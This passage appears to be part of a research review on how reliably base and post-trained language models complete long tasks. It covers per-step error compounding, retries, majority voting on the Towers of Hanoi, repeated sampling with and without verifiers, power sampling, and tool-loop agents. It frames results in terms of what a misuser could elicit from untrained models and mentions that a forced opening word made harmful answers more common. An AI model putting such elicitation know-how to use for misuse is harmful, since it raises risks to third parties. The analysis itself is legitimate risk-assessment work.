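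The other assumption, that a model never repairs a mistake, is too pessimistic in principle, but perhaps not by much. *ReflectPO* (2026) had a stronger model read through Qwen3-8B's runs on two tests of multi-turn tool use. The stronger model found explicit errors in 79% of the runs on one test and 96% on the other, and Qwen3-8B didn't consistently detect them or recover. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), reports that models reviewing their own reasoning without an outside check don't reliably become more accurate, and can become less accurate. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their totals at every turn, the Gemma models with written-out reasoning did better early on but then ran out of room in the prompt. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the checks.

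### What longer tasks show

If an agent has the same independent chance p of getting each step right, its chance of completing an n-step task is p^n, which falls as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 agent runs and found that this curve fitted best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance dropped suddenly, with strong models staying near-perfect up to a certain task length and then failing.

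Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might run the same risk of failure in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time it takes a person. The agent would then have a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time, and it should reach 80% reliability on tasks about a third as long. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured a bigger gap, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The tasks that models could do 80% of the time were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the ones they could do half the time.

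Ord later took the shape of these curves as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves can't establish this. If each task has its own constant risk of failure, high for some and low for others, the agent fails the high-risk tasks early, and the long tasks it still completes are mostly low-risk. The overall risk then appears to decline even though the risk within each task stays constant.

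Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the risk declines. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data releases, it seemed to rise. That would fit with self-conditioning, but it could also mean that tasks which take people longer are disproportionately hard for models. The result from the newer release was less clear, and both results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

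### Why some tasks fail every time

The retry formula also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. That may be roughly true for any particular task, but success rates vary between tasks much more than the average suggests. Suppose a model solves each problem in one half of a set on 60% of attempts and never solves any in the other half. Its average success rate is 30%, for which the formula gives a 97% chance of solving a problem within ten tries, but ten tries at each problem would actually solve only about half of them.

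Real models behave much like this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, solved the average problem in a mathematics test 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them, but Iyengar calculated 61% from the actual success rates. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Trying a different model helps less than one might hope, since Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same problems.

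Agents also tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and about a fifth of the runs succeeded. If all the tasks had been equally hard, about 23 would have gone unsolved in all eight runs, but 83 did. Another 10 were solved every time, leaving only 35 where the outcome depended on luck. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

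Retries help more when a task is near the limit of a model's ability. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, the GPT and Claude agents succeeded on a further try in 34 of the 40 cases where their first try had worked, and in 12 of the 40 where it had failed. Retrying after a failure was useful, but it helped much less than it would have if the tries were independent.

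The split into bias and variance that Hägele and colleagues used shows what repetition can and can't remove. Averaging E answers shrinks only the variance:

error = bias² + variance / E

Averaging a model's answers reduces random errors, which go in different directions and cancel out, but not systematic errors, which all go the same way. Suppose a model's error is 10 on some scale, of which 8 is variance and 2 is bias. Averaging eight answers reduces the error to 3, and averaging 32 reduces it to 2.25, but averaging more answers can never bring it below 2.

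Retrying with a good checker can find a right answer that averaging would miss. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time and the right one 5% of the time, its average answer is badly wrong, but a checker that recognises the right answer has a 95% chance of finding it in about 60 tries. With such a checker, retries are useless only if the model never gives the right answer. Long tasks contain many steps, though, and the model fails the whole task if there is even one step it always gets wrong. For example, if it always gets one particular cell wrong in a twenty-cell spreadsheet, it can average 70% across all the cells and still have no chance of completing the sheet correctly.

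### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates step-by-step correction on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models had to write out the whole solution, and their success rate dropped to zero beyond about six disks.

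Each call to the model, gpt-4.1-mini, handled a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a short procedure for choosing the next move, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other history. The model replied with a move and the resulting position. The program discarded any reply that ran past 750 tokens or broke the format, and collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It then passed the winning position to the next call. The system completed all the moves without an error.

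To see why so small a lead is enough, assume the worst case, in which all the wrong replies agree with each other. If a reply is right with probability p, and the vote ends when one side leads by k, the right one wins with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

The model got roughly one reply in a thousand wrong, so a single unchecked run would have practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. Accepting a move only once it leads by two votes gives an estimated 35% chance of finishing without an error, and requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. But the steps have to stay small, because if each call had to produce several moves, matching replies would become rare and the number of replies needed would grow exponentially with the number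 of moves per call.

Voting would also correct random errors in the spreadsheet, without a checker. If the model is right 70% of the time, accepting an answer for each cell only once it leads by seven votes gives about a 95% chance of a perfect sheet, using roughly 350 calls. But voting makes an error more likely when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model gives one particular wrong answer for some cell 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the same vote picks the wrong answer about 95% of the time.

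Some of the model's errors in the puzzle did not seem random. When the researchers asked the model twice about each of 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times, which suggests that most errors were random. But one step in the full run needed 18 votes, and some of the replies to it had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Also, when the program repaired badly formatted replies, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding those replies reduced the problem, because replies with bad formatting often had faulty reasoning too.

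Voting worked very well here but gave Sinha and colleagues only a slight improvement. A likely reason is that their models voted while looking at a long history that contained earlier mistakes, which would push all the votes the same way, whereas every call in the puzzle started afresh.

The Towers of Hanoi is an especially convenient task. People already know a complete strategy, and it fits in a few lines. At each step, the model needs only the position of the disks and the last move. The steps are all similar, and each has only one right reply, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches. No move takes effect until the vote is over, so rejected moves never have to be undone. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance, because they knew the right answer to every step. They acknowledge that a short conventional program would solve the puzzle, and say they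 wanted to test whether the model could carry out a plan, not whether it could find one.

Few jobs come in this form. Meyerson and colleagues say the central open question is whether there are important problems that nobody can split into steps this small, or that are too expensive to split. In a preliminary experiment, the model also did the splitting, and the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers 95% of the time. But multiplication has a single right answer and a well-known method.

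They didn't test a base model either, but their cost formula gives some idea of how one would do. Cost is inversely proportional to the share of replies the program can use, so a model that broke the format half the time would cost twice as much as one that never did. It could still finish if its usable replies were right more often than wrong.

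## Experiments that sample base models many times on single-answer problems

Given hundreds or thousands of attempts, base models solve far more mathematics and programming problems than they do on the first try. But in these experiments, researchers usually use an answer key to find the right attempt. An operator who wants something new from a model has no answer key, so a very important question is how much of the extra ability the operator can use without one.

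### Having the right answer and finding it

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 answers from the post-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems after 100 attempts and for 98.44% (126 problems) after 10,000. They then tried to choose an answer without using the key, either by taking the most common one or by using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The method that gained most from the extra attempts chose correctly on 40.50% of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.41% (53 problems) with 10,000.

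Voting fails here because it picks the most common answer, and right answers are rare. If a model gets a problem right once in 500 attempts, 10,000 attempts contain about 20 right answers and 9,980 wrong ones, and some wrong answer will usually have far more than 20 votes. A person could read all the answers instead, but at a minute each that would take about four weeks of full-time work for a single problem.

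When a verifier is available to identify correct answers, higher coverage means more problems solved. Brown and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a post-trained model, in a tool loop on real software faults, and used each project's own tests to identify successful fixes. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults in one attempt and 56% within 250. Five attempts with this model fixed slightly more faults than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about a fifth of the price. However, for 11.3% of the problems, the tests could give different results on the same fix.

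Coverage rose for true base models too, sometimes sharply. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems in one attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

The Pythia result on MATH may be partly due to luck, because many of the answers are small whole numbers that a model could hit by chance in ten thousand tries. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 right answers and found over 90% of it sound, but all of those answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school problems. A program that passes a set of tests is much harder to produce by luck. On CodeContests, all eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, scored zero after 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code. Repeated sampling can't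 make up for knowledge that a model never acquired, at least within any realistic budget.

Where coverage did rise, it often followed a simple curve:

coverage after k attempts ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Models from the same family had similarly shaped curves, but the weaker ones needed a roughly fixed multiple of the stronger ones' attempts to reach the same coverage. So for an operator with a good verifier, the main drawback of a weaker model is that it needs more attempts, provided its coverage isn't zero.

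The gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it also appears in a modern base model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base 16 attempts at each of the 120 problems from four years of AIME, the harder contest. Single attempts were right 10% of the time, and at least one of the 16 attempts was right for 30% of the problems. Taking the most common answer to each problem gave 16.7% accuracy, averaged over the four years. An operator without an answer key would have got about a third of the improvement that the extra attempts made possible.

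### What reinforcement learning adds

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model when its final result is correct, and it greatly improves success on the first try. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it also lets models solve problems they could not solve before. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, a Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics, and general Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem and no worked examples in the prompt.

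The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores over one training run on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The scores are for Omni-MATH problems that the researchers held back from training, and for MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

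| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, first-attempt success nearly tripled while coverage fell by five points. MATH500 is weaker evidence because coverage changed little, rising slightly at first and ending less than a point below where it started. The base model also already covered 96% of the problems, which left little room for improvement. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

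Yue and colleagues also checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind right answers to problems the models rarely solved. On the grade-school test, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge.

These judgments may be a little generous. One of the AIME solutions that they print as correct is to a problem about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. Qwen2.5-7B uses the right formula, but it writes one total as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out, so the model still gets the correct answer of 73.

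An operator with a verifier can roughly match the first-attempt accuracy of a model trained with reinforcement learning by sampling its base model about four times. In a larger run by Zhang and colleagues, the trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.8% of the AIME problems on the first attempt, and the base model solved 20.8% within four. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the trained version solved 28.3% on the first attempt and the base model 27.3% within four. With 256 attempts, the smaller model solved 61.4% of the problems with the training and 61.6% without it. The smaller base model's answers were about half as long as the trained version's, so four of them took about twice as much text as one answer from the trained model.

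This happens partly because training makes a model's attempts more alike. Zhang and colleagues compared the first 300 characters of 16 answers to the same problem. On average, the base model produced 15.6 different openings and the trained model produced 3.2. The trained model is therefore more likely than the base model to repeat an approach that has already failed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind makes existing solutions easier to sample and doesn't create new ones. That seems right for the runs they studied, but it doesn't hold for all training. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised coverage well above the base model's.

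Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, went further by combining the two kinds of training. GRPO, the usual method of reinforcement learning in these experiments, has a model attempt each problem several times and compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards

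The model learns to favour attempts with a positive advantage. If every attempt fails, all the rewards and advantages are 0, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems. In each round, Cai and colleagues therefore picked 20 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them, and then went back to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

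Several of their five starting models were already post-trained. The clearest base model among them, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 40% to 52% on AIME 2024 at 256 attempts, and from 27% to 46% on AIME 2025. Some of the other starting scores are oddly low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, which suggests that something in the test set-up lowered its score. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the models adapting to the set-up. The general result still fits with what Yue and colleagues saw in distillation, which is that a small amount of outside help can let a model solve new problems.

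### Sharpening the model's own probabilities

A model's own probabilities can serve as a rough judge when there is no verifier. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, noticed that reinforcement learning seems to concentrate a model on answers that already had high probability. They looked for a way to get the same effect without training, and proposed sampling from what they call the power distribution:

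new probability of an answer ∝ (original probability)^α

They set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Each probability covers the whole answer, including the reasoning.

Lowering the temperature, a standard setting in sampling programs, is a cruder way of doing this because it sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model starts with A 40% of the time and always finishes the same way, and starts with B 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings. The answer that starts with A is the most probable, at 40% against 30% for each of the others. Sharpening one token at a time makes the model start with B 84% of the time, while sharpening whole answers makes it start with A 61% of the time, because each answer that starts with B is less probable than the one that starts with A.

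Nobody can calculate the new probabilities directly, since that would require adding up over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate them with Metropolis–Hastings, a statistical method that only needs to compare two candidates at a time:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, deletes everything after it and has the model write that part again.
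3. The program decides whether to keep the new version, using the formula below.
4. After ten such revisions, the model writes the next block. Later revisions can still go back to any earlier point.

chance of keeping the new version = min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^4 × q(old)/q(new))

In this formula, p is the model's ordinary probability for the text, and q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version. The program usually keeps a rewrite if the model assigns it a higher probability, and occasionally keeps one with a lower probability. The q terms stop the program from favouring a version merely because the rewriting step produces it often. The process does not use an answer key.

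Karan and Du compared this with plain sampling, low-temperature sampling and reinforcement learning on MATH problems. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. All figures are for a single final answer.

| Base model and test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
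| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. Much of the improvement could be achieved with a simpler method. Lowering the temperature accounted for 19 of the 25 points that the mathematics model gained over plain sampling on MATH500. Karan and Du also report good results for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but it is post-trained, so its results provide little evidence about base models.

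The price was about 8.8 times as many tokens as plain sampling. Each revision rewrites half of the text so far on average, so with N revisions per block, blocks of B tokens and an answer of T tokens, the multiplier is:

N × T / (4 × B) = 10 × 679 / (4 × 192) ≈ 8.8

The multiplier grows with the length of the answer, and with the same settings it would be about 88 for an answer ten times as long. Karan and Du point out that one pass of reinforcement learning over the same number of problems would take at least as much computation. But a trained model stays improved, whereas power sampling needs the extra computation for every answer.

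Other researchers soon made the method much faster. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, found that the original took 28 times as long as plain sampling on Qwen2.5-7B and 18 times as long on the mathematics model. Their version writes many candidates side by side and regularly replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. It took about 1.5 times as long as plain sampling and scored slightly higher on MATH500. This shortens the wait, but the computer still has to write all the candidates. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses short trial continuations to look ahead and takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as plain sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, skip revisions in stretches where the model is confident, which made their program up to 12.6 times faster than the original. The extra time and computation are no longer much of an obstacle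 for short answers.

It is less clear why the method works. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with realistic amounts of computation, these programs don't come close to the distribution they are meant to sample from. In one run of *Power-SMC* with 64 candidates, the final candidates had only six different beginnings among them. A much simpler program, which periodically kept the most probable partial answers and copied them, reproduced most of the gains. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution more closely, the improvements were inconsistent. They conclude that the benefit comes from selecting text to which the model already assigns high probability.

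Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, are more favourable to the original approach. Their program revises answers at points where the model suddenly becomes uncertain, since those are likely to be real decisions, such as which method of proof to use. In most settings it did better than choosing among complete answers, using a similar number of tokens. Both papers may be right, because Talwar and colleagues' simple program also selects while the answer is still being written.

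The method depends on right answers being more probable than wrong ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the best amount of sharpening for each question depends on the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers. It estimates this gap from how often the model's more probable answers agree with one another, and adjusts α accordingly. Where the model's most probable answer is wrong, sharpening lowers accuracy. According to *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026), power sampling can also make a later vote less accurate even when it puts more probability on correct reasoning.

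### A few borrowed words

Karan and Du's results came mostly from problems of moderate difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tried the same method, power sampling, on AIME problems, which the base model usually gets wrong. On the 2025 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 13.75% with power sampling and 13.33% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. On the 2024 problems, it scored 9.58% with power sampling and 16.67% with greedy decoding. An 8-billion-parameter model did worse with power sampling than with greedy decoding on both years' problems.

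The long answers seem to have caused some of the trouble. The share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% with ordinary sampling to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Base models assign high probability to repetitive text, so a method that looks for probable text will sometimes find it.

Even on MATH-500, power sampling added only 2.4 to 3.5 points in these tests. The gain was probably smaller because Zhang and colleagues compared it with sampling at a fairly low temperature, while Karan and Du's headline comparison was with no sharpening. Power sampling didn't increase coverage either. In eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems with it and 408 without. These results don't settle how well the method can work, since Zhou and colleagues report gains on the 2026 AIME problems with their improved version, but sharpening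 clearly gets less reliable as the problems get harder.

Zhang and colleagues then examined what reinforcement learning had changed. They ran the base model and its trained version side by side on the same text. The base model continued as usual unless the two models' most probable next tokens differed, in which case the program inserted the trained model's choice. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions, but they raised first-attempt success from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. That is 90.5% of the gain from training, with a margin of error from 77% to 109%.

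The base model wrote 96% of the tokens, but the borrowed ones changed its answers a great deal because it continued from them. Answers became nearly twice as long. In one case, the base model had just added up a total when the borrowed word "Wait" led it to check whether it had counted something twice. But in successful answers to problems that the base model had otherwise failed every time, about three quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording.

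All of these answers began with "Alright", as the trained model's answers usually do. Forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. This figure is rough, because repeated tests of the unaided base model gave scores from about 8.2% to 10.3%, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues found much bigger effects in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). When they made Olmo-3-7B start its answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its score on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%. The answers also got longer, but Olmo's opening still helped when the researchers cut all its answers to the same length.

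An operator could find such an opening without an answer key. Wang and colleagues took the 20 most probable openings, had the model answer 30 problems 16 times with each, and chose the opening that made its answers agree with each other most. Generating those 9,600 answers takes little compute with a 7-billion-parameter model. Starting Olmo's answers with "I'm sorry" also made it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, while starting them with "Okay," made harmful answers more common.

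The effect comes from the training data. Late in pretraining, Olmo's developers had included worked reasoning written by other models, and 83% of those texts start with "Okay". To test whether this was the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that material and repeated this stage of the training. The model then scored 37% on MATH-500 when its answers started with "Chicken", up from 2% with the original data, because it had learned to associate the word with worked reasoning.

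Olmo-3-7B is a base model because its developers trained it only to predict text, but some of that text was written to teach reasoning. Results for such models may not carry over to older ones like Pythia. They are also relevant to Ruthenis's remark that nobody had found a simple prompt that makes base models agentic. A trick of this kind works only if the training data contains suitable examples. If developers start adding records of agents at work to pretraining, somebody may well find an opening that brings out agentic behaviour too.

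Zhang and colleagues found that later choices mattered more than the opening. After "Alright", the other borrowed tokens added 5.2 points. Their problems were mostly harder than those in MATH-500, their model was smaller, and they cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, while Wang and colleagues allowed almost four times as many. Any of these differences could explain why one word helped less in their experiment.

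Simple rules couldn't replace the later choices. Inserting "Wait" at points where the trained model often used it lowered the score to 4.5%, and inserting it after an "Alright" opening lowered it to 0.3%. The base model's uncertainty predicted well where the two models would differ most, but limiting power sampling to those points didn't help. The base model had no way to pick the right word at those points, so the program relied on an already trained model to do it. An operator who had that trained model would use it directly.

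### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Together, these experiments are good evidence that modern base models have much more mathematical ability than they show in one attempt. Reinforcement learning on the scale tested here mostly makes that ability dependable, and a temperature setting or a well-chosen first word can sometimes produce a fair part of the same improvement. But even after 256 attempts, Qwen3-4B-Base had found no right answer to 38% of the AIME problems, and it may have solved some of the others by luck.

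Contest problems are almost ideal for repeated sampling because a program can instantly compare the answer, a single number, with the key, and a wrong attempt only uses a little computing time. Some work that a misuser might want is similar, particularly code that the operator can test on their own computer. But the only real test of a plan that has to work on other people may be to carry it out, in which case having a thousand candidate plans is not much more useful than having one.

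Developers also deliberately prepare their models for mathematics, for example by including worked reasoning in the training data, as Olmo's developers did. A base model may have had no comparable training in a less popular skill, in which case repeated sampling or a clever opening would elicit little.

Power sampling rewrites text, but this can't undo actions an agent has already taken, and it would take a lot of compute over the tens of thousands of tokens that a long job can require. The pattern in mathematics may not hold for agents, and researchers got a different result when they compared base and trained models that could use tools.

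## Experiments that put models without agent training in tool loops

Few researchers have published success rates for true base models in a tool loop, and the ones discussed here worked mostly with one text game. The larger and newer experiments use models that already follow instructions and lack only agent training.

### Household chores in a text game

The best-known results are from 2022, when Yao and colleagues ran PaLM-540B on the Wikipedia questions and on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The agent gets a goal, such as cooling a pan and putting it on the countertop. It types commands to walk around, open things and pick them up, and after each command it reads a line of text describing the result. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert program more than 50 steps to finish.

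The prompt contained two worked examples of the same kind of chore. The researchers tried six versions, which differed only in the examples they used and their order. On average, PaLM finished 57% of 134 new games, ranging from 48% with the worst version of the prompt to 71% with the best. BUTLER, a program that had learned by imitating 100,000 expert runs of each kind of chore, reached 37% at best. PaLM's average success rate was 83% on chores that involved heating things and 24% on those that involved finding two objects and putting them in the same place.

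The other test was WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy something that fits a customer's request. Given one worked example, PaLM met every requirement for 40% of 500 requests. Programs trained on human shopping sessions did so for about 29%, and expert human shoppers did so for 60%.

In 2022, a large base model could already work as a modest agent with no agent training and one or two examples to follow. The conditions were easy, though, because the tasks were short and simulated, and a wrong command in ALFWorld usually wasted only a step.

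The agent also depended heavily on its examples. Yao and colleagues credited the thoughts that PaLM wrote between actions, because the best prompt without them reached only 45%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* disputes this, attributing the method's success to examples that closely matched the task rather than to mixing thoughts with actions or to the content of the thoughts. If that's right, a base model can do a job only when the operator has a worked record of nearly the same job, which is easy to get for routine work but hard to get for anything new.

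Smaller base models benefited less from the loop. On the Wikipedia questions, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with thoughts and tools than with any of three simpler prompts, including one that just asked for the answer. Yao and colleagues then trained both models on 3,000 successful runs, after which thoughts and tools worked better than the simpler prompts. The trained 8-billion-parameter model did better with tools than the untrained 62-billion-parameter model did with any prompt. The small models could apparently carry out the procedure but had failed to learn it from a handful of examples.

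*Towards Autonomous Agents* (Dutta and Hsiao, 2024) is one of the few papers that directly compares base models with their post-trained versions in the same loop. Dutta and Hsiao ran eight small open models on ALFWorld for 12 hours each, using the original examples. Faster models played more games in that time.

| Model | Training | Games finished | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | 25 of 62 | 40% |
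| Gemma-2-9B-it | Post-trained | 37 of 59 | 62% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Base | 16 of 57 | 28% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Post-trained | 14 of 54 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Base | 15 of 103 | 14% |
| Llama-2-7B | Base | 4 of 50 | 8% |

Post-training improved Gemma's results considerably but not Mistral's. With about 60 games per model, a gap of less than roughly 17 points could easily be chance, so the Gemma improvement is probably real and the Mistral models are indistinguishable. The choice of base model mattered at least as much as post-training. Gemma's base version beat the post-trained Mistral and came within a point of Phi-3-medium, a larger post-trained model from Microsoft that finished 12 of 29 games.

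The models failed in similar ways whether or not they had been post-trained. They tried to take an object from a place where it wasn't, and repeated the command until they reached the 50-step limit. Asked for a clean cloth, the base Gemma model picked up a hand towel and then kept trying to clean it and put it down. The post-trained Gemma model, asked to examine a CD under a desk lamp, looked for the lamp first, couldn't pick it up, and then searched for the CD only in places the model had already visited.

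Dutta and Hsiao also tried letting the post-trained Gemma model learn from its failures. After a failed attempt, the program reset the house, had the model write down what went wrong, and put that note at the top of the next prompt, for up to nine further attempts. The model completed two of the games it had first failed. In two others, it wrote that it had been stuck in a loop and would do something different next time, but went back to the same fridge in every attempt. Retrying from a clean start helps little if an agent repeats its mistake, even if it can describe that mistake.

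The prompt for this experiment contained extra examples of self-correction, which seem to have changed the results even before the agent corrected anything. On its first attempts, the agent finished two games it had failed with the ordinary prompt and failed two it had finished. Some of this may be chance, but it fits the brittleness other researchers found.

### Why developers give base models questions instead

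Qin and colleagues judged end-to-end tests of base models infeasible, so they built APTBench, which doesn't require running an agent. They take a record of a successfully completed job, cut it off partway through, and ask the model what should come next. In some questions, the model chooses the best plan from several options, and the wrong ones are usually damaged versions of the right one. In others, it has to write the next command exactly. A third type tests narrower skills, such as finding the lines of code that contain a bug. APTBench has 3,727 questions about software work and 2,255 about online research, and most prompts include three worked examples.

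This test is much easier than a tool loop because the model only has to supply one step, always after a history in which everything has gone well. In a loop, it would have to continue from its own mistakes.

Even so, the scores show how performance varied with model size. On the software questions, Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters averaged 24%, 39%, 42% and 42%. On the research questions, they averaged 29%, 41%, 42% and 46%. Qin and colleagues conclude that agent skills emerge above some minimum size. That is a fairly bold reading, since only one model was below the supposed threshold, but scores clearly rose much less between 4 and 30 billion parameters than between 1.7 and 4 billion. On the software questions, Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, averaged 53%, and Seed-OSS, with only 36 billion, averaged 50%.

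Models of similar size could score very differently. Qwen3-4B scored 39% on the software questions and SmolLM3-3B 24%. Among models with around 100 billion parameters, GLM-4.5-Air scored 42% and Llama 4 Scout 35%. Qin and colleagues attribute this to whether developers had prepared the pretraining data with agents in mind. That's plausible, but these models differ in other ways, and nobody varied the data while holding the rest fixed.

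The hardest questions for judging a base-model agent ask for the next command. When fixing faults in code, Kimi K2 wrote exactly the expected command 30% of the time and Qwen3-8B 28%. These figures aren't success rates per step, because a different command may work just as well. GLM-4.5, a very large model, scored zero on these questions, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. The zero looks more like trouble with the format or the very long prompts than a lack of ability, but in a real loop it would have stopped the agent completely.

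Base models did better at choosing a fix for an error during software installation. Qwen3-8B picked the right one 61% of the time and Kimi K2 86%. But the question states that something has gone wrong and lists solutions, one of which is correct. An agent working on its own has to detect the problem and come up with the solution.

APTBench scores correlate strongly with how well the post-trained versions of the same models repair real software faults. The benchmark therefore helps developers predict how good an agent a base model will become. Developers have little reason to measure how well the base model works as an agent without further training, which is what someone who plans to use it that way needs to know.

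The same is true of *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a base model from the Russian technology company Yandex. Yandex gave every base model in the comparison the same fine-tuning on agent data before testing it as an agent, and tested single steps for models that couldn't yet complete a whole job. The shortage of direct tests therefore reflects what developers need at least as much as failed attempts. With so few direct tests, base models could be either much worse or somewhat better in a modern tool loop than people assume.

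### Sixty-four attempts with a search tool

In the mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with their trained versions when both got enough attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* asks whether this still happens when the model can use a tool. The researchers measured pass@(k,T), which is pass@k with the interaction depth capped at T rounds. They ran n attempts at each problem, counted the c that succeeded within T rounds, and calculated:

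pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

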